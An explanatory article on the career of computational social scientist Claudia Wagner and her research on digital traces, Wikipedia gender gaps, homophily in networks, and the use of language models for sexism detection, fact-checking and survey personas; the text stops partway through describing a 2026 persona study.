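# Claudia Wagner: career and research of a computational social scientist at GESIS and RWTH Aachen

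## Who is Claudia Wagner, and how did she reach her present posts?

Claudia Wagner is a computer scientist who studies societies through the data that people leave online. Her field, computational social science, uses large digital datasets and computational methods to study social behaviour. As of 2026, she holds two posts in Germany, as full professor for Applied Computational Social Sciences at RWTH Aachen University and as a scientific director at GESIS – Leibniz Institute for the Social Sciences, where she heads the department of Computational Social Science. *Towards a Safer Web for Women* introduces her with both titles as a keynote speaker for the 2026 Workshop on Protecting Women Online. She has also belonged to the external faculty of the Complexity Science Hub (CSH), a research institute in Vienna, since January 2021, according to CSH's *Claudia Wagner*.

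Wagner's field uses digital behavioural data, also called digital traces, which are records of what people do online, such as posts, clicks, links and edits. Unlike survey answers, in which people report what they do or think, traces record things people did, usually for reasons unrelated to research. This makes traces plentiful but awkward to use, because a platform's users are rarely a fair sample of a country and the same click can mean several things. Wagner works on these methodological problems and on how digitalisation affects society. GESIS gives the example of studying when digital platforms put minorities at a disadvantage. CSH adds sexism and perception bias to her subjects, and places them in "algorithmically infused societies", where algorithms and human behaviour shape each other.

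GESIS provides social scientists with data, survey expertise and research tools. One of its services is the GESIS Panel, a standing group of respondents recruited by random sampling, through which researchers elsewhere can collect survey data (MZES, *Alexander Wenz elected to the Scientific Advisory Board of the GESIS Panel*). Wagner's department does comparable work for digital traces. Its staff write software to observe online behaviour directly and study the quality of the resulting data.

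She directs the department with Sebastian Stier, a professor of computational social science at the University of Mannheim who studies how digital media affect societies and democratic processes. GESIS now calls Stier a scientific director, so older web pages that describe him as interim director are out of date. Combining a GESIS post with a university chair is common at the institute. For example, according to GESIS, Katrin Weller, who led a team in the same department until 2024, directs the institute's data services and is a professor in Düsseldorf. GESIS also used a joint appointment procedure with Mannheim when it advertised for a new head of survey design and methodology in 2025.

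### Graz, 2007–2013

Wagner trained in Graz, Austria, where she was also a research assistant at JOANNEUM RESEARCH, an applied research company, from 2007 to 2013. She received her master's degree in computer science from Graz University of Technology in 2009. These dates come from Elevate's *Claudia Wagner*, the Elevate festival's speaker biography. She kept the JOANNEUM job through her doctorate, and papers from 2012 and 2013 still list the company as her address, while most of her co-authors list the university.

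Before finishing her doctorate, she did several research internships abroad. Two were in California, with the Social Computation group at HP Labs and the Augmented Social Cognition group at Xerox PARC. A third was at the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute in Britain. These were computing laboratories, but the names of the two Californian groups reflect the subject she later settled on, how people act together through machines.

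In 2011 the Austrian Academy of Sciences awarded her a DOC-fFORTE fellowship, a grant for women doing doctorates in research and technology. Elevate lists the funded topic as the structure, semantics and usage of social streams, almost the exact title of the thesis she completed two years later.

### The doctoral thesis

Graz University of Technology awarded Wagner her doctorate in 2013 for her thesis, *Emergent structure, semantics and usage of social streams*. A social stream is a running sequence of short messages written by many people, such as Twitter. Its order is "emergent" because nobody designs it. Any shared vocabulary or recognisable structure comes from users' separate choices about which hashtags to invent, whom to follow and when to reply.

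The project began with a narrower aim. In *Exploring the Wisdom of the Tweets*, Wagner (2010) planned to find out whether knowledge can be acquired from streams like Twitter's and, if so, what kind. She expected to produce a network model for defining and comparing streams, and an experimental prototype that would extract "semantic models" from them, meaning machine-readable accounts of which concepts belong to a subject and how they are related. The plan treated people's behaviour mainly as a source of information about other things. It appeared at the Extended Semantic Web Conference, which is for researchers who want computers to work with the meaning of web content.

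A first version of the network model was ready by May 2010, and Wagner gave a talk on it. The abstract introduces the model as a "tweetonomy" (VideoLectures, 2010), a word that echoes "folksonomy", the loose classification that arises when many people label the same things with keywords of their choice. In a network model of this sort, the nodes are users, messages and message contents, such as hashtags and links, and the connections show which of them occur together. The abstract also describes measures for comparing one collection of messages with another. A researcher might, for instance, compare everything posted under one hashtag with everything posted by a chosen group of users.

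Wagner opens both abstracts by conceding that a single Twitter message, then limited to 140 characters, may hold little wisdom. She therefore worked with collections, since anything to be learned must come from many messages taken together. In the talk, she then applied the model to Twitter data and looked for emerging semantics in selected streams.

The 2010 plan does not mention usage, but by the time of the fellowship Wagner had added it to structure and semantics. For example, in *Meaning as Collective Use* (2013), published during her doctoral years, Posch, Wagner and colleagues tested whether data about how people use a hashtag can predict its semantic category, the kind of thing it refers to. If it can, a computer can learn something about a hashtag's meaning without relying only on the words of the messages.

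Wagner was also first author of a study with Philipp Singer, Lisa Posch and Markus Strohmaier that looked at the readers of messages rather than their writers. A short message often makes sense only to people who already know its context, so the team estimated what a stream's audience knows and used the estimate to interpret the messages. They found that this could help, but how much depended on the structure of the stream. This modest finding connects the three nouns in the thesis title, since the meaning of a message depends on who reads it and on how the stream is structured.

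The clearest result of the period concerns tagging, the practice of labelling web content with freely chosen keywords. Although no central authority fixes the vocabulary, the descriptions that users give an item often stabilize, and further tags then hardly change the overall description. In *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (2013), Wagner, Singer, Strohmaier and Bernardo Huberman asked how to measure this stability and what causes it. Users might imitate the tags they see, or they might choose the same words independently because they share background knowledge. The stability might also come from language itself, in which a few words are always very common and most are rare.

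The information theorist W. Li, whose work the team cited, showed in 1992 that even random texts have a lopsided distribution of word frequencies, so a lopsided distribution of tags is weak evidence that users agree. Wagner and her co-authors compared tag streams produced by different mechanisms. Streams that combined imitation with shared background knowledge stabilized faster and became more stable than streams produced by imitation alone or by the regularities of language alone. Users' shared knowledge therefore contributes to the effect, along with copying other people's tags.

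Other papers of the time were closer to social science, as their aim was to explain users' behaviour for its own sake. In *Understanding co-evolution of social and content networks on Twitter*, Singer, Wagner and Strohmaier (2012) studied how users' social ties and the content they post change together over time. In *When social bots attack*, Wagner, Mitter and colleagues (2012) modelled which users are susceptible to social bots, programs that imitate people in online networks.

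### From postdoctoral researcher to director

Wagner joined GESIS as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2013. Its department of Computational Social Science was new that year. In 2014 she and Strohmaier published *Computational Social Science for the World Wide Web* in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which applied the new field's name to work that had grown out of web research. She also began to cover a wider range of subjects, speaking in 2014 about food and culture at Yahoo Labs, Telefónica and Indiana University, and in 2015 about gender inequality in Wikipedia at the Wikimedia Foundation.

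She later led the department's Data Science team, which studied social phenomena in social media and in online and offline social networks. She also became professor for Data Science at the University of Koblenz-Landau, at W1, the junior grade on the German professorial scale. GESIS does not date the appointment, but she probably started around the winter of 2017/18 or somewhat later. Elevate still presented her as a postdoctoral researcher in 2017, and the first Koblenz course on her GESIS teaching list is a research practical from that winter.

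The Aachen chair is a W3 professorship, the highest grade. Neither GESIS nor CSH gives a starting date for it or for the directorship at GESIS, though both place the Koblenz-Landau post before them. The earliest Aachen course on the list is *Algorithmic Societies*, which she taught with three colleagues in the winter of 2021. A year later she was giving an introductory lecture course with the same name as her chair. These dates are consistent with an appointment to the chair in 2021 or 2022, but don't confirm it. There is no similar evidence for when she became a director at GESIS.

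Wagner's place in author lists changed as she rose in rank. GESIS lists 24 journal articles by her, all co-written. She is the first author of three of the four that date from 2014 to 2016, and the last author of seven of the nine published since 2022. In computer science and many neighbouring fields, the last place usually goes to the senior member of a team. The first author of much of her recent work, including the studies that use language models, is someone else, often a younger colleague.

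Most of her best-paper awards were also shared. GESIS counts four from international conferences, in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2015. According to the University of Mannheim's page *Prof. Dr. Markus Strohmaier*, the last two went to *When politicians talk*, about how German parties converse on Twitter, and *Mining cross-cultural relations from Wikipedia*, about European food cultures. Haiko Lietz was first author of the Twitter paper and Paul Laufer of the Wikipedia paper, and Wagner was second author of both. A fifth award, for a paper on the difficulty of sharing harmful Twitter data for research, came from a workshop in 2023.

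### The collaboration with Markus Strohmaier

Strohmaier's career closely parallels Wagner's at nearly every stage. He was an assistant professor at Graz University of Technology from 2007 to 2013, when she took both her degrees there. He spent 2010 and 2011 as a visiting scientist at PARC, where she was an intern at some point. In 2013 he founded the Computational Social Science department at GESIS, and he directed it until 2017 while also professor for Web Science at Koblenz-Landau. From 2017 to 2021 he held the chair for Computational Social Sciences and Humanities at RWTH Aachen. He now has a chair in data science at Mannheim, remains GESIS's scientific coordinator for digital behavioural data, and is, like Wagner, on the external faculty in Vienna.

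The dates do not fully support the idea that Wagner followed her former professor from place to place. She taught her first listed course in Aachen in the year his chair there ended, and he was one of her co-teachers. Her chair, however, has a different title from his. At GESIS, several years may separate the end of his directorship from the beginning of hers.

Their joint publications are better documented. They go back at least to a 2011 paper at a workshop on social data on the web (Wagner, Strohmaier and He, 2011), and Strohmaier co-wrote ten of the 24 journal articles on the GESIS list. Two of the ten discuss the field as a whole. *Computational social science: Obstacles and opportunities*, published in *Science* in 2020, has fifteen authors, and Wagner is listed last only because most of the names are in alphabetical order. *Measuring algorithmically infused societies*, published in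 *Nature* in 2021, lists Wagner first and Strohmaier second. Both were also part of a team of five, with Max Pellert as first author, that gave psychological questionnaires to language models in a 2024 paper.

Wagner has also put a good deal of work into the institutions of computational social science. With Nicola Perra, Emilio Ferrara, Michael Macy and others she organised a summer school on its methods, first in Sardinia in 2017 and again in each of the next two years. She helped to run the tenth International Conference on Web and Social Media in 2016, co-edited its proceedings, and now sits on the steering committee of that conference series, as well as on that of a second one, devoted to social network analysis. She advises the Digital Society graduate school in North Rhine-Westphalia. At GESIS she coordinates the development of new instruments for collecting and analysing digital traces,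 and in 2025 she, Stier and Maria Zens wrote an introductory guide for researchers who are new to such data, *What is Digital Behavioral Data?*

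## What did she find about behaviour and inequality online?

### Hashtags on Twitter

In the hashtag study from Wagner's doctoral years, on which she was second author, Posch and colleagues tested whether a hashtag's category can be inferred solely from how people use it. They started with popular hashtags that other researchers had sorted by hand into eight categories, including sports, politics, technology and "idioms", which are conversational tags such as #dontyouhate. They picked ten at random from each category, favouring heavily used ones, then dropped tags that had too few tweets or belonged to two categories. This removed the celebrity category and left 64 hashtags in seven categories. The team collected about 95,000 English tweets with these tags on each of three occasions in spring 2012, and recorded whom the users who posted them followed and were followed by.

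They used this material to compute measures of how hashtags were used, such as the share of tweets with a link, the overlap between a hashtag's authors and their followers, and how much the set of authors changed from month to month. Idiom hashtags differed most from the rest. Their tweets had few links, and their authors changed quickly. Technology hashtags had a stable following. Only the overlap measures separated them from political hashtags, which the same people were more likely to both write and read.

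The team then trained classifiers to guess a hashtag's category. As a baseline, they shuffled the category labels 100 times and trained on the scrambled data. Classifiers that used behaviour alone did significantly better than this baseline. Classifiers that used the words of the tweets did better still, and adding behaviour to words brought no significant gain. How people use a hashtag therefore indicates something about its meaning, but less than the text does. The team expected behaviour to matter more for streams of images or video, which they did not test. The evidence is limited because the study had only about nine hashtags per category.

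### Men and women on Wikipedia

Wagner has also studied the articles that Wikipedia's volunteers write and link to one another. Other researchers had already established that most of these volunteers are men, and Wagner asked whether the articles treat men and women alike. In 2015 she and her co-authors checked three outside lists of notable people against six language editions of Wikipedia. They found no significant difference in how likely the men and women on the lists were to have an article.

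A year later, in *Women through the glass ceiling*, Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016) pointed out a weakness in this test. The lists may favour men, and if a woman has to achieve more than a man to get on a list, equal coverage of the list hides an unequal standard. The team therefore compared the fame of the women and men who had articles. If it is harder for women to get an article, the women who have one should on average be better known than the men. They measured fame by counting the language editions that had an article on each person.

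The English edition then had 893,380 biographies of people whose gender the team could determine, and 15.5% were about women. The analysis covered the 590,741 with usable birth dates. Among people born since 1900, women appeared in about 12% more editions than men, after the team accounted for profession and decade of birth. Among the least known of them, those with an article in only one edition, men also outnumbered women by more than chance would predict. Women born before 1900 appeared in about 4% fewer editions than men, and the team claimed no glass ceiling for that group.

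In a random sample of 5,998 people born in the twentieth century, the women also attracted Google searches from more regions and in more months than the men did. This evidence is weaker because the team could not adjust the search data for year of birth or profession. Neither measure identifies the cause. Editors may apply a stricter standard to women, men may write more articles about themselves, or the newspapers and books that editors rely on may cover women less.

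The links between articles showed a clearer gap. In biographies of people born since 1900, 45% of links from women's articles led to other women, compared with about 17% expected from random linking. Only 10.5% of links from men's articles led to women, although this shortfall was not statistically significant. The team also ranked the biographies by PageRank, a search-engine measure that favours pages with many links from other highly ranked pages. Women born since 1900 made up a smaller share of every level of the ranking than of the articles as a whole.

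Wagner and her co-authors concluded that editors favour men when creating links, but their comparison does not establish this. Their random networks reproduced features such as the number of links per article but did not account for profession, and editors have good reason to link an article on one footballer to articles on others.

To compare language, the team examined the opening sections of the English articles. They took the 200 words and two-word phrases most strongly associated with each gender and counted how many were about family, relationships or gender. For people born before 1900, these made up 15% of the women's list and 2% of the men's. For people born later, the figures were 9.5% and 3%, and the difference was no longer significant.

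They also tested a psychological theory that people describe the successes of their own group in general terms and those of outsiders in specific ones. For example, "he is a bad actor" is more general than "he failed in this play". Because adjectives tend to generalise, Wagner and colleagues counted how many of the positive and negative words were adjectives. Adjectives made up 28.0% of positive words for men and 25.5% for women, and 13.5% of negative words for men and 13.7% for women. Both differences fit the theory and remained after controlling for profession and century of birth, but they are very small, especially the one for negative words.

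The 2016 analysis covered mainly the English edition of Wikipedia and only two genders. Within those limits, the studies found no gender gap in the coverage of people on established lists, but they did find signs that less famous women faced a higher bar. They also found that links were markedly separated by gender, and that differences in language were either slight or confined to older biographies.

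### Minorities in networks

The separation in Wikipedia's links resembles homophily, people's tendency to form ties with others like them. The Wikipedia team concluded by calling for ranking methods that would not penalise minorities because of homophily. In *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018) worked out how such a penalty arises. Fariba Karimi was first author and Wagner third of five.

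Their model builds a network one person at a time. Each newcomer forms a fixed number of ties, and prefers people who already have many ties and who belong to the favoured group. The probability that newcomer *j* chooses person *i* is

$$P(j \to i) = \frac{k_i \, h_{ij}}{\sum_{n} k_n \, h_{nj}}.$$

Here *k* is the number of ties a person already has, *h* is the homophily between the two people's groups, and the sum is over everyone already in the network. In the simplest version, *h* is the same for ties within either group, and the value for ties between groups is 1 − *h*. At *h* = 0 people connect only with the other group, at *h* = 1 they connect only with their own, and at *h* = 0.5 group membership makes no difference.

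A minority that makes up 20% of a network holds half of all link ends at *h* = 0, because every tie has one end in the minority. At 0.5 it holds 20%, in proportion to its size. Above 0.5 its share falls below 20%, and its members have the most trouble attracting ties at around 0.8. At that point the majority largely ignores them, while the majority's best-connected members still draw some newcomers away from the minority. At *h* = 1 the groups no longer compete and the minority's share recovers. But complete separation is a poor remedy, because information then stopped passing between the groups in the team's simulations.

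The team compared these predictions with four real networks, in which they looked at the people or papers with the most ties.

| Network | Minority | Homophily (minority, majority) | Minority among the top ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual contacts, Brazil | Sex workers, 40% | 0, 0 | Over-represented |
| Online dating site | Smaller of two groups, 44% | 0.2, 0.17 | Over-represented |
| Co-authors in computer science | Women, 22% | 0.57, 0.56 | Slightly under-represented |
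| Citations between physics papers | Papers in classical statistical mechanics, 37% | 0.8, 1.0 | Strongly under-represented |

The pattern fits the model, though four such different networks are better as illustrations of the mechanism than as proof. Karimi and colleagues also calculated a correction for rankings. In an example with *h* = 0.8 and a minority of 20%, a ranking that places everyone with at least 20 ties in the top tenth includes too few minority members. Lowering the threshold to 14 for the minority and raising it to 22 for the majority would restore proportional representation. They also suggested that minority members could form more ties, but conceded that such behaviour is hard to change.

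The model assumes that all members of a group behave alike and that every tie is mutual, but Twitter follows and Wikipedia links have a direction. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, a later study that includes direction, found that when both groups are homophilic, a minority can reach a fair rank only if it is the more homophilic of the two. Closer ties within a minority can therefore help or harm it, depending on the conditions. *Stronger together?* (2024) introduces the term "homophily trap" for the harmful cases, in which more contact within the minority reduces its opportunities in the wider network.

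Homophily also affects how large people think a minority is. Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017) studied this effect in *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, which appeared in a journal in 2019 with Wagner as third of six authors. Psychologists had long known that people sometimes overestimate how common their own traits are (false consensus) and sometimes underestimate it (false uniqueness). Most explanations relied on motives or habits of thought, such as wishful thinking. Lee's team asked how much of the error would arise if people simply judged society by the people they know. They measured the error by dividing the minority's share among a person's contacts by its true share, so 1 means an accurate view.

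Suppose, for example, that 20 of a village's 100 inhabitants belong to a minority and that everyone knows ten others. Each minority member knows six people from the minority and four from the majority. That makes 80 ties between the groups, so each of the 80 majority members knows, on average, one person from the minority and nine from the majority. Judging by their contacts, majority members would put the minority at 10% of the village, half its true share, which is a bias of 0.5. Minority members would put it at 60%, three times its true share, which is a bias of 3. Both groups would overestimate their own size, even without any prejudice in their reasoning.

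To see whether real estimates follow this pattern, the team surveyed 101 people in the United States, 99 in Germany and 100 in South Korea. Participants reported whether they had traits such as smoking or giving to charity, how common each trait was among people they met face to face, and how common they thought it was in their country. The team compared the national estimates with national surveys. In strongly homophilic circles, minority members overestimated the minority's size and majority members underestimated it. Where homophily was low, the errors were much smaller or reversed. Smaller minorities produced larger errors.

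This evidence is suggestive, but the same people estimated both their social circle and their country. Anyone who tends to assume that others are like them could inflate both figures, which would then agree for a reason unrelated to networks. The samples were also small and came from online panels, and 86% of the German participants were men. People sometimes overestimated the size of very small minorities, where the model predicts an underestimate. Lee and colleagues suggest that random error explains this, since an estimate of a tiny group has little room to be too low.

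The team also calculated what members of six real networks would believe if they relied only on their contacts. A model with one homophily value for both groups failed for the programming site GitHub, where about 6% of the users in the data were women. A model with separate values for the minority and the majority fit all six networks well. In simulations, people could improve their estimates by averaging them with their contacts' estimates, but only where contacts were mostly from the other group, because contacts in homophilic networks shared the same distorted view. The model leaves out polls and news, which real people can also read.

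### Errors in digital traces

All these studies draw conclusions about people from their digital traces. Survey researchers have long checked such inferences with the Total Survey Error framework, which separates errors in measuring a concept from errors in representing a population. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) adapted it to digital traces in *TED-On*. Indira Sen was the first of five authors and Wagner the last, and a shorter version appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2021. The paper's running example is a researcher who uses tweets to study whether American voters approve of the president.

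Problems can start with construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept the researcher has in mind. Survey respondents say whether they approve of how the president is handling the job, whereas a friendly tweet may be about the president's private life. Using Twitter adds two errors. The first is platform affordances error, which occurs because Twitter's design and customs shape what people write, for instance when users keep unpopular opinions to themselves. The second is platform coverage error, which occurs because Twitter's users differ from voters and some accounts are bots or businesses.

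Next, the researcher has to find the relevant tweets. A search for "Trump" also returns tweets about Melania Trump or playing a trump card, and misses those that mention only "the president" (trace selection error). The researcher can filter out the irrelevant tweets later, but can recover the missing ones only by collecting the data again. People who tweet constantly about politics are also more likely to appear in the results, while teenagers or Spanish speakers may be missed because they use other words (user selection error).

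Cleaning and labelling the data can distort them further. A word list used to detect sentiment may misread slang, and a spam filter may delete genuine opinions. Software that infers users' gender from their photographs makes more mistakes for African Americans than for white Americans, which distorts any comparison between the groups. Sen and colleagues call faults from added information "augmentation errors" and faults from removing tweets or users "reduction errors".

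The last step is to turn the tweets into one figure. Counting every tweet gives prolific users more weight than averaging per person does (trace measurement error). The researcher may then adjust for differences between Twitter users and the population, but this can also fail (adjustment error). In a 2019 study, the survey researcher Josh Pasek and colleagues reweighted survey results to match the make-up of Twitter's users and still found no agreement between approval on Twitter and in the surveys. Sen's team suggest this may be because people who tweet about the president are not typical of Twitter users.

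The framework gives researchers a common vocabulary for documenting such problems. It does not estimate how large each error is or whether the errors cancel out, and its authors acknowledge that current techniques cannot fully remove some of them. It also sets out an idealised order of work, while many projects begin with whatever data a platform makes available.

### Measuring algorithmically infused societies

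In *Measuring algorithmically infused societies*, a 2021 perspective piece in *Nature*, Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues take the problem of platform design further. They define such societies as ones "whose very fabric is co-shaped by algorithmic and human behaviour". The article argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. It is the fullest statement of Wagner's approach among the papers she has led.

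Its central argument is that algorithms change both the behaviour researchers observe and the records they collect. Homophily is one of the article's examples. The theory grew out of settings such as schools, where pupils choose their friends. On a platform, a recommendation system suggests whom to befriend, so a network full of similar people may reflect the users' preferences, the system's suggestions or both. Designers may also build theories of homophily into such a system, which then helps to produce the pattern the theory describes. This makes Wagner's own network studies harder to interpret, because a homophily value estimated from a platform's data does not show which of these causes produced it.

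Measurements can alter behaviour in other ways. A traffic forecast changes which roads drivers take, and a popularity ranking makes the leading items more popular. Companies also change their algorithms without notice and show different versions to different users, so a measure that worked last year may no longer measure the same thing. Wagner and colleagues add that a poor measure can do harm when institutions act on it. Arrest records, for example, show whom the police arrested, not who committed crimes, and a system that treats the two as equivalent can repeat or worsen existing inequities.

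The article recommends that researchers state and justify the assumptions that connect their data to a concept, and say how algorithms may have influenced the data. They should compare competing measures on shared datasets and combine sources where possible, for instance by linking people's survey answers to their browsing records with their consent. Surveys are also imperfect, since people often misreport their phone use or physical activity. Researchers should develop theories by going back and forth between theory and data. They should also consider possible harms in advance, involve the people whom a measurement affects, and sometimes decide not to measure.

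Several of these aims conflict, as the authors recognise. Checking a measure for discrimination usually requires information about people's gender or ethnicity, but there may be privacy reasons not to collect it. Being open about how a measure works can also reveal personal information. The article leaves open who should settle such conflicts and how far quality standards from other fields suit platforms that keep changing. The companies that run the platforms also create a practical obstacle, because they decide which data and systems outside researchers may examine.

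## How did language models become tools in her research?

Wagner's studies of networks and Wikipedia relied on counting things such as links, ties and adjectives. Judging whether a tweet is sexist, or guessing how someone voted, takes more than counting, and her teams have increasingly used language models for such tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that can classify or produce language after training on large amounts of text. During training, the network repeatedly predicts a missing or next word, and a program adjusts its numerical settings to reduce the errors. Researchers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of one task, or they can describe the task in a written instruction, called a prompt. Researchers call it zero-shot use when they prompt a model that has had no training for the task.

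### Detecting sexism and hate speech

Wagner's collaborators first asked what sexism detectors measure. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on tweets found by keyword and labelled under differing definitions of sexism, which put their construct validity in doubt. In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) took their definition from psychology instead. Wagner was the last of the five authors.

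Psychologists have long measured sexist attitudes with scales, which are lists of statements that people accept or reject, such as "Men are better leaders than women." The team collected 941 such statements and removed duplicates and any that were too specific, for example to one country or religion, which left 764. From the best-known scales they derived four categories of sexist content: rules for how men and women should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, endorsements of inequality, and denials that inequality exists. They added a separate label for sexist phrasing, because an insult can be sexist without stating an opinion.

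Crowdworkers then used these categories to relabel tweets that earlier researchers had classed as sexist. They judged only 278 of 678 "hostile" tweets and 183 of 678 "benevolent" ones to be sexist. The team also collected new tweets by searching Twitter for the phrase "call me sexist, but". They deleted the phrase before labelling because it led readers to expect sexism. About 60% of these tweets were still labelled sexist.

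Next, crowdworkers changed sexist sentences as little as possible to make them harmless. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" might become "women are usually not as tall as men". A classifier that only reacts to certain words will get such pairs wrong. The team scored classifiers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A simple word-based classifier scored about 0.9 on the older tweets, but less than 0.7 when edited sentences replaced the non-sexist ones. It treated the name "Kat" as one of the strongest signs that a tweet was not sexist, because the data contained many non-sexist insults to a television personality of that name.

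Classifiers trained on some of the edited sentences performed better. The best on average was BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned on all the team's sources plus the edits. It still scored only 0.63 on the psychologists' statements, partly because academics' statements don't read like tweets. But even classifiers trained on the statements themselves reached only 0.72. Better models would also not fix the labels, which ignore who is speaking to whom and so can miss irony or a quotation.

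Edited sentences were useful but expensive, because people had to write them. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could do this work. They compared existing human edits with edits from three systems: Polyjuice (built on the older model GPT-2), Google's Flan-T5, and ChatGPT. Wagner was again the last author, this time of six. The team mixed each kind of edit with original messages, trained classifiers for sexism and hate speech on the mixtures, and tested the classifiers on data from other sources.

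Human edits produced the best hate speech classifiers, and ChatGPT's edits produced ones that were nearly as good. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. The main problem with the machine edits was that many failed to remove the sexism or hatred, or to add it where the task required. Flan-T5, for instance, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a stereotype. Two authors checked 600 machine edits by hand and found that 57% of those for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had not changed the label as intended. ChatGPT's failure rates were lower, at 14% and 42%.

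The comparison favoured people in one respect, because earlier researchers had already removed invalid human edits. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked before training, to see what full automation would achieve. Their result concerns the models of 2023, and it led them to recommend that people check the labels.

They also asked ChatGPT to label messages directly after showing it a few examples. It often beat the classifiers the team had trained, but did poorly on a sexism dataset published after ChatGPT's launch, so its training data may have included the older test data.

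### Checking facts

Two years later, Wagner worked with another team on *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), as the last of four authors. They gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The models were shown no examples and could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict".

OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73% of the claims it judged, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so it judged only about 42% of the whole set correctly. The older GPT-3.5 was right on 69% of the claims it judged, but it skipped far fewer and so judged about 58% of the set correctly.

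All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions (65% versus 79% accuracy for GPT-4o). Most models did no worse on claims made after their training data ended, and the two OpenAI models did clearly better, though newer claims can concern older events. Saju and colleagues suggest that the models may judge a claim partly by its tone and plausibility, but they did not test this explanation directly.

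Supplying models with evidence creates a different weakness, since the evidence can mislead them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave models evidence along with each claim. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Saju's team had also tested, judged 80% of the English claims correctly when the evidence was sound, but only 17% after Shah edited it to mislead.

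### Filling gaps in an election survey

Surveys have become more expensive and fewer people agree to take part, so researchers often rely on convenience samples of people who are easy to reach, such as students. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM can correct for the bias in such samples. An LLM is trained on text about many kinds of people, so it might be able to fill in what a sample of students leaves out. Wagner was the last of the paper's four authors.

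The team used interviews that the German Longitudinal Election Study conducted after the 2017 federal election. They hid the reported votes of a random 20% of respondents and predicted them from details such as age, education, religiosity, political attitudes and the party a person identified with. They fine-tuned small Llama models on four selections from the other 80%. For comparison, they trained conventional classifiers on the same selections and asked GPT-4o to predict the votes without giving it any examples.

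| Respondents used for training | Share of the survey | Best predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 80% | Fine-tuned models and conventional classifiers, about equal |
| Students | 6% | Fine-tuned models, especially for party shares |
| Residents of Thuringia | 5% | Fine-tuned models for individual votes, little difference for party shares |
| Unemployed people | 2% | GPT-4o without fine-tuning, by a small margin |

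Fine-tuning therefore helped most with samples that were biased but not tiny. The conventional classifiers trained only on students reached F1 scores of just 0.17 to 0.24, even with every survey variable. Zero-shot models tended to predict too many votes for parties at the political extremes and too few non-voters.

Even the best models often scored below 0.6 on the biased samples, and Holtdirk and colleagues call the method promising but not ready for use. They created the biased samples by cutting down a good survey, and real convenience samples may differ in other ways, such as in why people chose to take part. The 2017 results were probably in the models' training data, though the large zero-shot errors suggest that the models were not simply repeating them.

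### Personas from a population survey

Persona prompting, unlike fine-tuning, does not require answers to the question of interest. The researcher describes a person in the prompt and asks the model to answer as that person might. In *Vox Populi, vox AI?*, Leah von der Heyde, Anna-Carolina Haensch and Alexander Wenz had already built a persona for each respondent in the 2017 election study and asked GPT-3 how that person had voted. According to Holtdirk's team, the results were less accurate than those of comparable American work.

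One difficulty is deciding what a persona should contain. In *German General Social Survey Personas* (2025), Rupprecht, Fröhling, Wagner and Strohmaier published 5,246 personas, one for each participant in the 2023 German General Social Survey. Every persona includes basic facts such as age, sex, region and education, and users can add attitudes and habits. One example is a 58-year-old woman from a city in eastern Germany who favours unrestricted immigration for workers from outside the EU and is willing to share her political opinions.

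The team ranked the optional details by training a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, to predict each of 406 survey variables from the others. Variables that often helped to predict the rest ranked highest. Because no participant was asked every question, the average persona contains only about five of the eight top-ranked details.

The team then had five models answer 27 questions left out of the personas. They compared the models' overall answers with those of random forests trained on between 2 and 2,048 real respondents. The models with personas generally did better, especially when the random forests were trained on few respondents.

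### When do personas help?

Other researchers had reported both successes and failures with personas, with no clear pattern. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the survey questions could explain these mixed results. The paper had the same four authors as the persona collection, with Wagner now listed last.

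Their first hypothesis was that personas help most when people's answers vary widely. Without a persona, a model tends to give the majority's answer. That answer is usually right when nearly everyone agrees, and personal details can only lead the model away from it. But the model needs information about a person to predict which side they are on if the public is divided. In earlier work on labelling texts, however, models with personas had matched human labels best where people agreed.

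The team called the spread of answers "human response variation". For questions whose answers have no natural order, they measured it by normalised entropy:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\log_2 n}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Here *n* is the number of possible answers and *p* is the share of people who gave each one. Dividing by log₂ *n*, the largest value that *H* can take, puts all questions on a scale from 0 to 1. A yes-or-no question scores 1 if people split 50/50 and about 0.47 if they split 90/10. If everyone agrees, the score is 0.

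Entropy ignores the order of answers, which matters on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Suppose half of the respondents choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5. Normalised entropy is 0.43, the same as if they had chosen 3 and 4. The team therefore used dissention for ordered answers, a measure that accounts for each answer's distance from the average. Dissention is 1 for the polarised group and about 0.19 for the group that nearly agrees.

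Fröhling's team used four surveys: the general social surveys of the United States and Germany, and the American and German parts of the World Values Survey. They selected the ten questions whose answers varied least and the ten whose answers varied most from each survey. Half of the questions had ordered answers. For example, almost all Germans in the World Values Survey gave the same answer when asked whether they would object to unmarried couples as neighbours, while Americans were almost evenly divided on whether discrimination is the main reason for economic differences between Black and white people.

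Six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered each question once for every survey participant. The researchers then measured how far the models' overall distribution of answers was from the real one. They repeated the test without personas.

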